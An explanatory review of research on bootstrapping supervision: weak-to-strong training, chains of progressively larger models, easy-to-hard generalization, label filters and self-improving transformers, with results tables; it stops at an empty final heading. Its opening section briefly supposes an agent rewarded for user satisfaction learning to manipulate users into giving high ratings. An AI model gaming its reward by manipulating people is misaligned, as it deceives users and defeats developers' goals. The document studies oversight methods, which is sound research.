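# Bootstrapping supervision through chains of intermediate models and rising difficulty

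## What does it mean to bootstrap supervision, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Bootstrapping supervision is a family of methods for training AI models on tasks where people cannot reliably check the answers. The methods start with something people can check, such as the work of a less capable model or the answers to easy problems, and progress in small steps to stronger models or harder problems. At each step, a model answers a batch of questions, and either a somewhat stronger model or the same model trains on those answers. The newly trained model then answers the questions for the next step.

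Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal comes from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But nobody can judge an economic policy or the design of a transit system without waiting years to see how it turns out. For tasks like these, developers tend to use a measurable proxy, and a model that optimizes the proxy hard enough may stop serving the developers' actual goal. For instance, an agent rewarded for user satisfaction could learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

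Chat assistants learn partly from human raters, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) accepted that this works very well while raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They worried about a future model that writes a million lines of intricate code. Human overseers would be weaker than such a model, because they could not say with confidence whether its code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

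### Teachers, students and the gap between them

In each step, the *teacher* is the model that supplies the labels and the *student* is the model that trains on them. A label is an answer attached to a question. *Ground-truth labels* are answers known to be correct. A *pseudo-label* is a model's answer that is used in training as if it were correct. *Weak-to-strong training* means training a more capable model on labels from a less capable one.

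Burns and colleagues turned this into an experiment that researchers can run on existing models. They finetuned a small pretrained model (one that has already learned from a large body of text) on ground-truth labels, which made it the teacher. The teacher labelled a fresh set of examples, and a larger pretrained model trained on those pseudo-labels. A second copy of the larger model trained on ground-truth labels instead, to show how well it could do with perfect supervision. From the three scores they computed the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

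PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on ground-truth labels. If the teacher scores 60% on a test, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has made up 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

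PGR doesn't account for what the student could do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) used a different measure, recovery, which starts from the untrained student's score. On a set of science and commonsense questions, a teacher with 1 billion parameters scored 43.1%. The 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on ground truth. Recovery is therefore 12%, whereas PGR would be 83%, nearly all of it from the student's lead over the teacher before training. A high PGR alone is weak evidence that the teacher's labels improved the student much.

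Weak-to-strong training deals with labels that are sometimes wrong. A related problem arises when correct labels are available only for problems easier than the ones that matter. *Easy-to-hard generalization* means doing well on hard problems after training with correct labels only on easy ones. In a typical set-up, from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), competition mathematics problems come in five levels of difficulty. The model receives full solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5.

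In both kinds of experiment, the researchers have the correct answers but withhold them during training, then use them to score the result. This is unavoidable because nobody can compute a PGR without a ceiling, but it means the evidence comes from problems that people can already solve. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) warns that its findings may not carry over to questions that people can't reliably answer with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific ones.

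### One round of the loop, and two ladders to climb

A bootstrapping scheme repeats four moves.

1. **Label.** The current teacher answers a batch of questions that have no ground-truth labels.
2. **Filter.** Some rule throws out the pseudo-labels that look unreliable.
3. **Train.** The student trains on what is left, often together with the original ground-truth labels.
4. **Promote.** The student becomes the teacher, and the cycle starts again.

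A *round* is one pass through the four moves, and a *chain* is a series of models in which each student becomes the next teacher. Some schemes skip the filter, which works when the tasks are easy enough.

It is hard to decide which of the teacher's labels to keep. The oldest rule is to keep those about which the teacher is most confident, but this requires choosing a confidence threshold. According to *Self-Training*, a survey of the classical methods by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), a low threshold lets in wrong labels, while a high one relies heavily on a confidence score that may be inaccurate because the model learned it from few examples. The best threshold can also change from one round to the next. The survey also reports that a classifier that labels everything at once and retrains on all of it performs the same as before. Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the confidence score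 with a *trust function*, a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate whether a given label is correct. They then ran the whole loop, with each student serving as the next teacher. The trust function must be trained on ground-truth labels, though these can come from a different dataset with the same kind of question.

The loop can move to stronger models or to harder problems. In the first case, each model helps train a stronger one on the same problems, much as an amateur violinist can often coach a gifted child past the amateur's own level, and that child may later coach someone more gifted still. In the second, the same model works on increasingly hard problems, like a student whose textbook has answers for only the first few chapters. The student can master those chapters, work through the next one unaided, use the solutions that seem sound as a new answer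 key, and carry on.

Researchers have tried chains of models and rising difficulty both separately and together. Burns and colleagues used one set of chess puzzles and passed labels through increasingly large models. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, mostly used one small network and gave it increasingly long problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did some of both in mathematics. They trained their filter on an easier problem set with known answers, then used a small model to label a harder set for larger student models.

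The two ladders also carry different risks. On the strength ladder, each new student has abilities its teacher lacked, and it can use them where the teacher's labels are wrong. A model that climbs the difficulty ladder alone has only its own earlier answers to learn from, so any mistake the filter misses becomes part of its training data.

### Why a small step might work where a large one fails

It isn't obvious that this should work, because training rewards the student for matching the teacher, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that fitted only the weak labels would copy its teacher perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Two things could prevent the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

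Models can often do slightly more than their training covered. Lee and colleagues call this "transcendence". A network that has learned to add *n*-digit numbers will get some sums of *n* + 1 digits right, but seldom sums of 2*n* digits. If enough of the slightly longer sums are right, they can serve as training data for the next length, which is how their network went from 16-digit to 100-digit addition. Experiments with language models provide similar but weaker evidence. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, models trained on easy questions closed 70 to 100% of the performance gap between a model with no supervision and one trained on hard questions. That share may start to fall once the difference in difficulty is large enough. Some of the hard answers may also have been in the models' pretraining text, which the researchers could not rule out.

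The other possibility is that a strong student model already has the relevant knowledge, and training only needs to elicit it. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task is intended, and a fair number of them can be wrong. One of their experiments supports this rather directly, since finetuning on a weak teacher's flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read from the model's internal activations. They fitted a simple linear classifier to a pretrained model's activations, using ground-truth labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy. When they first finetuned the model on the weak labels and then fitted the same kind of classifier, accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 82% for full finetuning on ground truth.

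Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two open model families. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their weak teachers, but later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt transition, as one would expect if the teacher's labels draw on knowledge that pretraining has to supply. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave a mathematical version for a two-layer network. They assumed that pretraining had already narrowed the relevant concept down to a subspace of *s* dimensions, and proved that the student can then find it from roughly *s*^(3/2) weakly labeled examples, however many dimensions the full input has. The proof shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not that language models work this way, because it assumes the latent knowledge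 is already there.

Elicitation may also get harder with superhuman models. Today's models learned from text that people wrote, which contains many human-level answers to human-level questions. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and think it may make their results too optimistic, since a superhuman model's most important knowledge might never have appeared explicitly in its training text.

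The two explanations predict different results for chains. If the student already knows the task, the gap between teacher and student should matter little, and one jump should work about as well as several steps. The gap matters a great deal if a model can improve only slightly on its labels, which would make the intermediate steps worthwhile. Results so far are mixed. A chain beat a single jump in OpenAI's chess experiment, but in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which used another training method, every chain peaked below direct transfer from the smallest expert.

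### Where the idea came from

The loop is much older than the worry about superhuman models. In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern with a teacher's help, and then a second machine that uses "its own output instead of a teacher". Scudder found that the untaught machine never quite becomes the optimal detector, but performs almost as well in any practical case. This method became known as self-training, and for decades people mainly used it to learn from a large set of unlabelled examples when they had only a small labelled set.

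The version closest to a modern chain is Google's *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019). They trained an image classifier on labelled pictures, used it to label 300 million more, trained a larger classifier on both sets, and then repeated the process with the larger one as the teacher. The final model reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, 2 points above the previous best. However, every round of training included plenty of ground-truth labels, which are not available in the alignment problem.

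Burns and colleagues credit the use of bootstrapping in alignment partly to posts that Paul Christiano published in 2018 and 2019. The idea is that a weak agent with a long time to think can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee another. By the time of *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), Christiano had dropped the word "bootstrapping" as too broad. He also asked how far such a process can go. A policy (a rule for turning inputs into actions) is "reachable" if some chain leads to it in which each member is no better than what one can build from many copies of the previous member. If no such chain exists, an "obstruction" lies between the starting point and that policy, and taking more steps won't help.

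OpenAI made the idea a corporate plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and a four-year deadline. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use it to "iteratively align superintelligence". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team's co-leader said the team would ask the automated researcher to figure out how to align superintelligence. That is a bigger job than labelling data for a successor, and chains of labels are only one form it might take. The experiments by Burns and colleagues came out of the same team in December 2023. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes a later formulation called "nested scalable oversight", in which a trusted model oversees a stronger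 untrusted one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, is a related method that gives a human overseer several copies of the current model as helpers. To answer "Which is more water-soluble, table salt or table sugar?", the overseer might ask the copies how much of each dissolves in a litre of water and then compare the two figures. The model trains to reproduce the team's answers, so its teacher is always somewhat better than it is. In weak-to-strong training, by contrast, the teacher is worse than the student's potential, and any improvement on the teacher has to come from the way the student generalizes. Amplification therefore depends on breaking hard questions into easier ones, which bootstrapping doesn't require. Burns and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and a developer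 could give the overseer helpers first and then train a stronger student on the answers.

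## Does a chain of intermediate models beat one large jump?

Chains of intermediate models clearly beat single jumps on chess puzzles in two separate experiments, but their gains on language tasks have been small or absent. Whether a chain helps seems to depend on how much worse a single jump performs as the gap between teacher and student widens, and on how good a teacher each newly trained student makes.

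### The first test

Burns and colleagues ran the first test in 2023 on pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. For the language tasks, they converted 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment into questions with two possible answers. In the chess task, the model had to name the best first move in a puzzle from the website Lichess. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chat assistants.

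The results of single jumps varied by task. In chess, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, it fell as the student grew. On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. In reward modelling, it was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between teacher and student was fairly small.

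Each chain had three weak-to-strong steps and passed through two intermediate model sizes. In chess, accuracy with direct transfer flattened as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but with the chain it kept rising, and the largest students gained most. In preliminary experiments on the other tasks, the chain brought only small improvements in language and none in reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap grew. Small steps are better if they recover a large share of the gap and a big step recovers almost nothing. If a big step recovers at least as large a share, there is less reason to break it up.

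On the language tasks, changing the training objective helped much more. A new term rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they differ from the teacher's labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% in a single jump. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the gap between teacher and student was small. So a large jump can work well when training allows the student's answers to differ from the teacher's labels.

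### What the PGR formula predicts

The definition of PGR can be rearranged to give the student's score as a weighted average of the teacher's score and the ceiling:

student = (1 − PGR) × teacher + PGR × ceiling

Suppose the first teacher solves 20% of a test, and three increasingly large models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on ground-truth labels. The chain trains each model on labels from the one before it, while the jump trains the largest model directly on the first teacher's labels.

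| PGR on each small step | PGR on the jump | Chain, step 1 | Chain, step 2 | Chain, step 3 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 45% | 62.5% | 26% |
| 30% | 80% | 26% | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 25.8% | 31.2% | 26% |

The first row resembles chess. The first student closes half of the 20-point gap between its teacher and its own ceiling and reaches 30%. The next closes half of a 30-point gap and reaches 45%, and the last reaches 62.5%. The single jump recovers only a tenth of its 60-point gap. In the second row, which is more like the language tasks, the jump wins easily. But a higher PGR alone doesn't guarantee that the jump wins. If the small steps each have a PGR of 30%, the jump needs a PGR above 49% to beat the chain.

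The third row is a problem for Burns and colleagues' explanation. When PGR is the same for small and large gaps, a chain still beats one large jump, because its last student has a better teacher and recovers the same share of the remaining gap. A flat PGR therefore predicts a gain, though a smaller one than in chess. Yet PGR in reward modelling was roughly flat or rising, and the chain didn't help.

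Part of the answer may be noise. In the third row, the chain recovers about 19% of the whole gap and the jump 10%. If the real gap were 10 points, the two would differ by less than one point, which a preliminary experiment could easily miss. The formula may also overrate the intermediate models. It treats a student that scores 30% after training on pseudo-labels as equal, as a teacher, to a model that scores 30% after training on ground-truth labels. The PGRs that Burns and colleagues measured for single jumps all came from teachers trained on ground-truth labels, but from the second step on, a chain uses teachers trained on pseudo-labels.

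### Why a student may be a poor teacher

Two teachers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, and a student may copy some kinds of mistake more readily than others. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) calculated this effect exactly for a linear student trained to minimize squared error. The student copies all of the teacher's error that it can represent and drops the rest. Its total error is the copied error plus the error it would have had with perfect labels. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

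Li and Cai don't study chains, but their result implies that the last step of a chain gains nothing if the larger model can represent everything the intermediate model can and has enough pseudo-labels. The larger model then reproduces the intermediate model exactly, including its mistakes. The chain could still beat one large jump, but only because of its first step, in which the intermediate model may drop some of the first teacher's errors that the larger model would have copied.

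Real networks don't follow the linear case exactly. Burns and colleagues found that students of every size copied some of their teachers' errors, but that larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to imitate them. This makes the last step look better than in the linear case and the intermediate steps look worse. A medium-sized student copies more of the first teacher's mistakes than the largest model would in a direct jump, and then passes them on as labels. Burns and colleagues also found in early experiments that students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. Errors that one student has already copied are presumably among the easier ones to imitate, although nobody seems to have measured this along a chain.

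A student model may also gain less from a teacher that closely resembles it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tries to explain how a student that scores 60% can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75%. It proposes that the two models have different knowledge, so their combined knowledge exceeds what either has alone. The researchers paired four small models with three larger ones and tested on 15 language tasks whether the similarity between the teacher and the untrained student predicted how much the student gained. Li and Cai cite this work as evidence that such complementary knowledge matters beyond the teacher's accuracy. If so, short steps have a drawback, because neighbouring sizes in one model family learned from much the same text and probably share many gaps in knowledge.

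Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) ran a small experiment with OpenAI's commercial models that shows how much can go wrong. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, they wanted to teach a strong model to talk like a pirate without making it less accurate. Their weak teachers, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, could write in this style but were unreliable on facts. One of them, Falcon-7B, wrote that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. In the chain, a weak model taught GPT-3.5-turbo, which then taught GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o graded the final student's answers for content and for style on a scale of 1 to 10.

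On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the final model in the chain scored between 2.9 and 5.3 for content, depending on the first teacher. Somerstep and colleagues' own method scored between 7.1 and 7.6. It shows the unmodified strong model a few of the weak answers as examples of the style, has it write new answers to the training questions, and trains it on those. The chain usually taught the pirate style at least as well, but it also passed on many bad answers. The researchers conclude that the chain gave some protection against lost accuracy but still corrupted the strong model too much.

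This test is harsh because the teachers could teach the student only style, so training could lower its accuracy much more than raise it. But GPT-4o-mini could have beaten Falcon on facts throughout and still have been worse after training than before. Somerstep and colleagues therefore count weak-to-strong generalization as real only if the student also beats a copy of itself that didn't get this training.

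Keeping the model the same size and repeating the labelling doesn't seem to help either. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, used Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets, including mathematics, planning and fact-checking. Each model trained on labels from the next smaller one. It then relabelled the same questions, and a second copy of it trained on the new labels. The second copy got fewer answers right than the first. Mixing the smaller model's labels back in recovered some of the loss, but training on those labels alone still worked best.

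Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety. The strong model had already replaced some of its teacher's correct answers with wrong ones, and relabelling turned those mistakes into training data. The labels also became closer to the model's existing predictions, which left it less to learn from. This isn't a fair test of a chain through rising sizes, because the second student had no abilities that its teacher lacked. It does suggest that the larger model at each step has to contribute something beyond another round of training.

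This seems to conflict with the pirate experiment, where a strong model's own answers made the best training data. Timing may explain the difference. In the pirate experiment, the model wrote its answers before any training on weak labels, so its factual knowledge was still intact. The Qwen models had already learned some of their teachers' errors before they relabelled the data.

Chains also did worse than direct transfer in the 2026 experiments on same-family on-policy distillation, but those results may be only weak evidence about students that train on a fixed set of labels.

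### Filtering the labels at every step

If the problem with chains is that models pass on their errors, the obvious remedy is to remove the errors before each student trains. Zhou and colleagues tested an idealized version of this for a single step. They trained students on only the correct weak labels, then added the wrong ones back in increasing proportions. The students did best on the correct labels alone. In practice, sorting labels this way requires already having the answers.

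The trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues try to get close to this ideal. Building and using one takes four steps.

1. The teacher answers a set of questions with known answers, and the researchers mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. They record the teacher's internal activations in its last layer, at the last token (roughly, the last word fragment) of each answer. A small network learns to predict from these activations whether the answer was right.
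3. The teacher answers a new set of questions without known answers, and the small network gives each answer a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The researchers rank the answers by score and keep those at the top. The student trains only on these.

The trust function works better when it uses the teacher's activations at the last token of the answer, after the teacher has processed both the question and its complete answer. In a chess test, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 96% of the time with that token, compared with 74% for the last token of the question. The signal therefore reflects more than how hard the puzzle looks. The filter also adds little computation, because the teacher already computes these activations when it produces the label.

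In the chess experiments, the first teacher was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Without training, the Qwen3 models scored essentially zero, often because they failed to write a valid move. The researchers therefore briefly trained the teacher on 10,000 puzzles with ground-truth labels, after which it solved 6.9% of the test puzzles. Every student then trained once through 50,000 puzzles, regardless of which method had selected the puzzles.

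About 95% of the labels the filter kept were correct, even though the teacher was poor. To find so many correct moves, the filter must have had a much larger pool of puzzles to choose from. Simpler filters did worse. When the researchers kept the labels to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 37.5%, slightly below the 38.1% it reached with random labels. When they kept the labels for which the teacher stated the highest confidence, the student scored 33.4%.

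Uzunoğlu and colleagues built the chain from successively larger Qwen3 models, ending with the 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| How the student trained | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the 0.6B teacher, unfiltered | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, unfiltered | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Directly from the 0.6B teacher, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
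| Directly from an 8B teacher, filtered | – | – | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground-truth labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

At 14 billion parameters, the filter alone added 6 points and the chain alone added 1. Together they added about 10, so each seems to make the other more useful. The filtered chain's lead over the filtered jump grew from 1.5 points at 4 billion parameters to 4.1 at 14 billion, a pattern that did not appear without the filter.

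The unfiltered chain's one-point gain is roughly what the PGR formula predicts. The unfiltered jump to the largest student had a PGR of 94%. If the last step of the chain had matched that PGR, the student would have scored about 39.7%, but it scored 39.1%. When PGR is that high, the teacher's score has little weight in the formula, so a better teacher can't improve the student's score much.

But a PGR of 94% is very strange for a teacher that solves only 6.9% of puzzles. More than nine in ten of the unfiltered labels must have been wrong, but the student did almost as well as one trained only on correct moves. It probably learned to read the written board description and answer in the right format, and got the rest from chess it had picked up in pretraining, since it can't have learned much chess from labels like these.

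Burns and colleagues also used Lichess puzzles, and their smallest teachers produced a PGR near zero. The two experiments differ in models, training method and amount of data, so it is hard to say why their results differ. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 students had little opportunity to learn the teacher's errors, because they made only one pass through their data and updated only a small set of added weights.

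### How weak labels beat ground truth

The filtered 14-billion-parameter students did better than the one with ground-truth labels, which seems impossible if ground truth is supposed to be a ceiling. It helps to know that the ground-truth student trained on 50,000 puzzles chosen at random, whereas the filter chose its own. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran two further experiments, using direct transfer from the smallest teacher, to separate the effect of the puzzles from the effect of the labels. These are the scores for the 14-billion-parameter student. (The paper gives the ground-truth score as 39.9 here and 40.0 in the chain comparison.)

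| Puzzles | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Teacher's | 38.1 |
| Random, with the filter's mix of difficulty | Teacher's | 35.9 |
| Random | Ground truth | 39.9 |
| Chosen by the filter | Ground truth | 43.6 |
| Chosen by the filter | Teacher's | 44.1 |

Most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the filter's puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the score was almost as high. So the result doesn't really show that weak labels are better than correct ones.

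The remaining half point may come from flaws in the official solutions. Fewer than 5% of the retained labels disagreed with those solutions. The researchers checked the disagreements with Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, and it often rated the teacher's move above the official one. Many puzzles evidently have more than one good answer, but the dataset accepts only one.

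Why the filter's puzzles were so useful is less clear. They were easier than average, since a weak teacher mostly gets easy puzzles right, and easy puzzles could help by easing students into the task. To test this, the researchers picked random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty and used the teacher's unfiltered labels. This helped the smaller students, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model rising from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the filter. But it slightly hurt the two largest students, so an easier mix with mostly wrong labels doesn't explain their gains from the filter.

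Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report training a student on random puzzles of matching difficulty with *ground-truth* labels. If that student had also reached 43 or 44%, easy puzzles with correct answers would explain nearly all of the gain. If it had stayed near 40%, something else about the particular puzzles that the teacher can identify as solved would have to matter. The researchers did find that the filtered examples pushed the student's weights in more consistent directions than other selections did. That could be why the student learned more from them, but it could equally be a side effect of their being easy and correct.

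### How far the chess result goes

This is the best result so far for a chain of models, but every step depended on ground-truth labels. The first teacher needed 10,000 labelled puzzles before it could play at all, and the filter needed additional ones. The filter is a trust function that interprets the activations of one particular model, so each student that becomes a teacher needs a new filter. The paper notes that Lichess has enough puzzles to train "neural trust functions and successive students" over several iterations, but doesn't specify whether each step used new labelled puzzles or reused the same ones. Either way, correct answers entered the chain through the filter, if not through the student's own training data.

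How serious this is depends on where the labels can come from. The chess filter was trained on the same kind of puzzles it was later applied to, which is the easiest case. In single-step experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that a filter also worked well on other datasets with the same form of question, but failed when the form changed. A filter trained on chess ranked a correct multiple-choice answer above a wrong one only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Supervising a model on problems that people can't solve would require easier problems of the same form with known answers, and a filter that stays accurate as the problems get harder. The chain experiment didn't test either condition.

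The number of labels may be less of an obstacle. With 1,000 labelled puzzles instead of 50,000, the trust function still ranked right answers above wrong ones 84% of the time. It is unclear whether a chain would still work with a filter of that quality at every step.

The choice of model family may also have made the chain look more effective than it is. In chess, single filtered jumps with another family, OLMo 2, fell well short of training on correct labels. A teacher that solved 28.5% of puzzles brought the 13-billion-parameter student to 41.5%, against a ceiling of 54.5%, for a PGR of 50%. The 7-billion-parameter student's PGR was about the same. The PGR formula predicts that going through the 7-billion-parameter model would lift the largest student to about 48%. Because a single jump leaves so much room for improvement, a chain of OLMo 2 models would be a much better test of whether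 students make good teachers, but the published chain covers only Qwen3.

The chain's advantage also depends on which jump it is compared with. The filtered chain scored 4.1 points more than a jump from the smallest teacher, but only 2.1 more than a filtered jump from an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had not been through the chain. So about half of the advantage came from having a bigger model supply the last set of labels. The paper's significance tests compare filtered students with ground-truth students, so they don't settle whether the remaining 2.1 points are more than chance. In the situation that motivates this research, the best available teachers would be people and the models they can already check, so a chain would have to improve on a direct jump from those teachers.

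Combining several weak teachers can also produce a better one. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a series of small models on the same easy questions with known answers. Each new model concentrated on the parts of the answers that earlier ones had got wrong. They stopped adding models once a new one's error was no lower than that of the pretrained model it started from. The small models then answered hard questions together, with more weight on the more accurate ones, and a strong student trained on their combined answers. This improved the student by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of question and by about 2.4% on harder ones, compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training.

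These gains are modest, but no teacher in the scheme learns from another model's labels, so none can inherit another's mistakes. The drawback is that all the teachers are small. Pooling their answers can cancel out individual errors, but it can't supply knowledge that they all lack. The larger intermediate models in a chain are meant to supply that knowledge.

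## How can a model learn harder problems from its own answers?

Lee and colleagues trained a single small network on progressively harder problems, starting with products of 5-digit numbers, until it could multiply 10-digit numbers. Beyond the easy problems, the network had only its own answers to learn from, so in most tasks the researchers needed a way to discard wrong answers without knowing the right ones.

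### The loop

The network has 14 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and starts from random weights. Its tasks are addition, multiplication, copying or reversing a string of digits, and finding the shortest path through a maze. Each has an obvious measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits or the number of moves in the path.

1. Generate 2 million problems with ground-truth labels (5 million for multiplication and mazes), up to a starting difficulty *d*₀, and train the network on them.
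2. Generate 50,000 slightly harder problems, usually with one more digit or one more move, and have the network answer them.
3. If the task needs a filter, discard the suspicious answers.
4. Add the rest to the training data and continue training the same network. Each training example has a 50% chance of coming from the newest set. Otherwise it comes from the ground-truth data or an earlier round.
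5. Raise the difficulty and return to step 2.

In one version of addition, the labelled sums had up to 16 digits. The network trained on them for 10,000 steps, then each later round added one digit and trained for another 1,500 steps. At that pace it takes 84 rounds to reach 100 digits, by which time the network has produced 4.2 million pseudo-labels, about twice the number of ground-truth labels. The ground-truth labels remain in the training data throughout, but they cover only the easy problems.

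### What worked without a filter

That version was reverse addition, in which the network reads and writes numbers with the ones digit first. It needed no filter, and the network stayed nearly perfect up to about 100 digits. The network did equally well at copying and reversing strings, progressing from 10 digits to more than 120 after about 100 rounds.

On ordinary addition, the network started from sums of up to 10 digits, but its accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. The network has to write the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the far right. For example, 45555 + 54444 is 99999, but adding one to the second number changes every digit of the answer. In reverse addition, each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry from the step before.

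Multiplication also failed, even though the network wrote out its intermediate steps. Going straight from 5-by-5-digit problems to 6-by-6 was too big a step, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time, with 6-by-1 problems before 6-by-2 and so on. After seven rounds, the network still got only 13.7% of 6-by-6 problems right. In mazes, the process broke down in an *error avalanche*, in which wrong pseudo-labels in one round cause more wrong ones in the next.

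### Two filters that don't need the answers

When the network fails on longer problems, its answers are often too short, and in multiplication it tends to skip intermediate steps. The *length filter* therefore compares all the answers in a batch and discards any that are much shorter than the longest one. The margin was 2 characters for addition and 10 for multiplication. The filter can't detect a wrong digit, and with a margin of 2 it can keep a sum that is one digit too short, because the sum of two *n*-digit numbers has *n* or *n* + 1 digits.

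The other filter is a majority vote among separately trained copies of the network. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies gave it. For mazes, they used three copies and required all three to agree. A majority vote can also use repeated answers from one language model to the same question, but in these experiments each copy gives only its most likely answer, so the variety has to come from training.

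| Task | Ground-truth labels up to | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Collapsed within 10 rounds | Over 98% correct up to 70 digits (length) |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 13.7% on 6 by 6 after 7 rounds | Nearly perfect on 9 by 9 by round 31 (vote and length) |
| Mazes with longer paths | 9 moves | Collapsed | About 30 moves (vote) |

In multiplication, voting helped more than the length filter, and the two together worked best. Voting also kept the pseudo-labels more than 99.7% correct in a separate maze experiment, in which the mazes grew but the paths stayed at 9 moves.

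### What agreement costs

After their initial training, the five copies averaged only 31% on 5-by-6 multiplication. Among the problems on which at least four copies agreed, 93.3% of the answers were correct. The vote achieves this by throwing most of the data away. If each copy is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least four of the five are right is

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

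With *p* = 0.31, this is about 3.5%, so only about 1,700 of 50,000 problems would get four correct answers. The next table shows how quickly the yield changes with accuracy and the strictness of the rule.

| Accuracy of each copy | At least 3 of 5 correct | At least 4 of 5 correct | All 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 17.7% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 33.7% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |

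The real copies weren't independent. Some products are easier than others, so the copies probably tended to succeed on the same ones. If all five were right on the same 31% of problems, the vote would keep all of those, but they would be the easiest of the new batch, and the network would learn less about the hard ones than you would expect from the difficulty label.

Lee and colleagues also avoided the worst case by introducing 5-by-6 problems only after several rounds on smaller ones such as 2-by-6, so the copies had improved by the time they had to label the larger problems. As the table shows, the vote keeps most of the data at 90% accuracy but almost none after a step that is too large. Discarding data matters little when a program can generate millions of new multiplication problems, but it would matter much more if the supply of questions were limited.

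A more basic weakness of voting is that it can't remove a mistake that the copies share. If four copies make the same error, the wrong answer passes as easily as a right one, and all of them then train on it. When multiplying a 5-digit number by a 6-digit number, four copies making independent errors would almost never agree on a wrong 10- or 11-digit answer, so nearly all the agreed answers should have been correct. Only 93.3% were, which means that about one in 15 agreed answers was a shared mistake.

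The copies therefore have to stay different from each other. When all five trained on the same self-generated data, they did worse on larger problems than when each one labelled its own. Sharing the initial ground-truth data made little difference, perhaps because it had 5 million examples. More data did not make up for the lack of voting, since a single network trained on five times as many unfiltered pseudo-labels did worse than one trained on the normal amount.

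### Voting against a rule-based verifier

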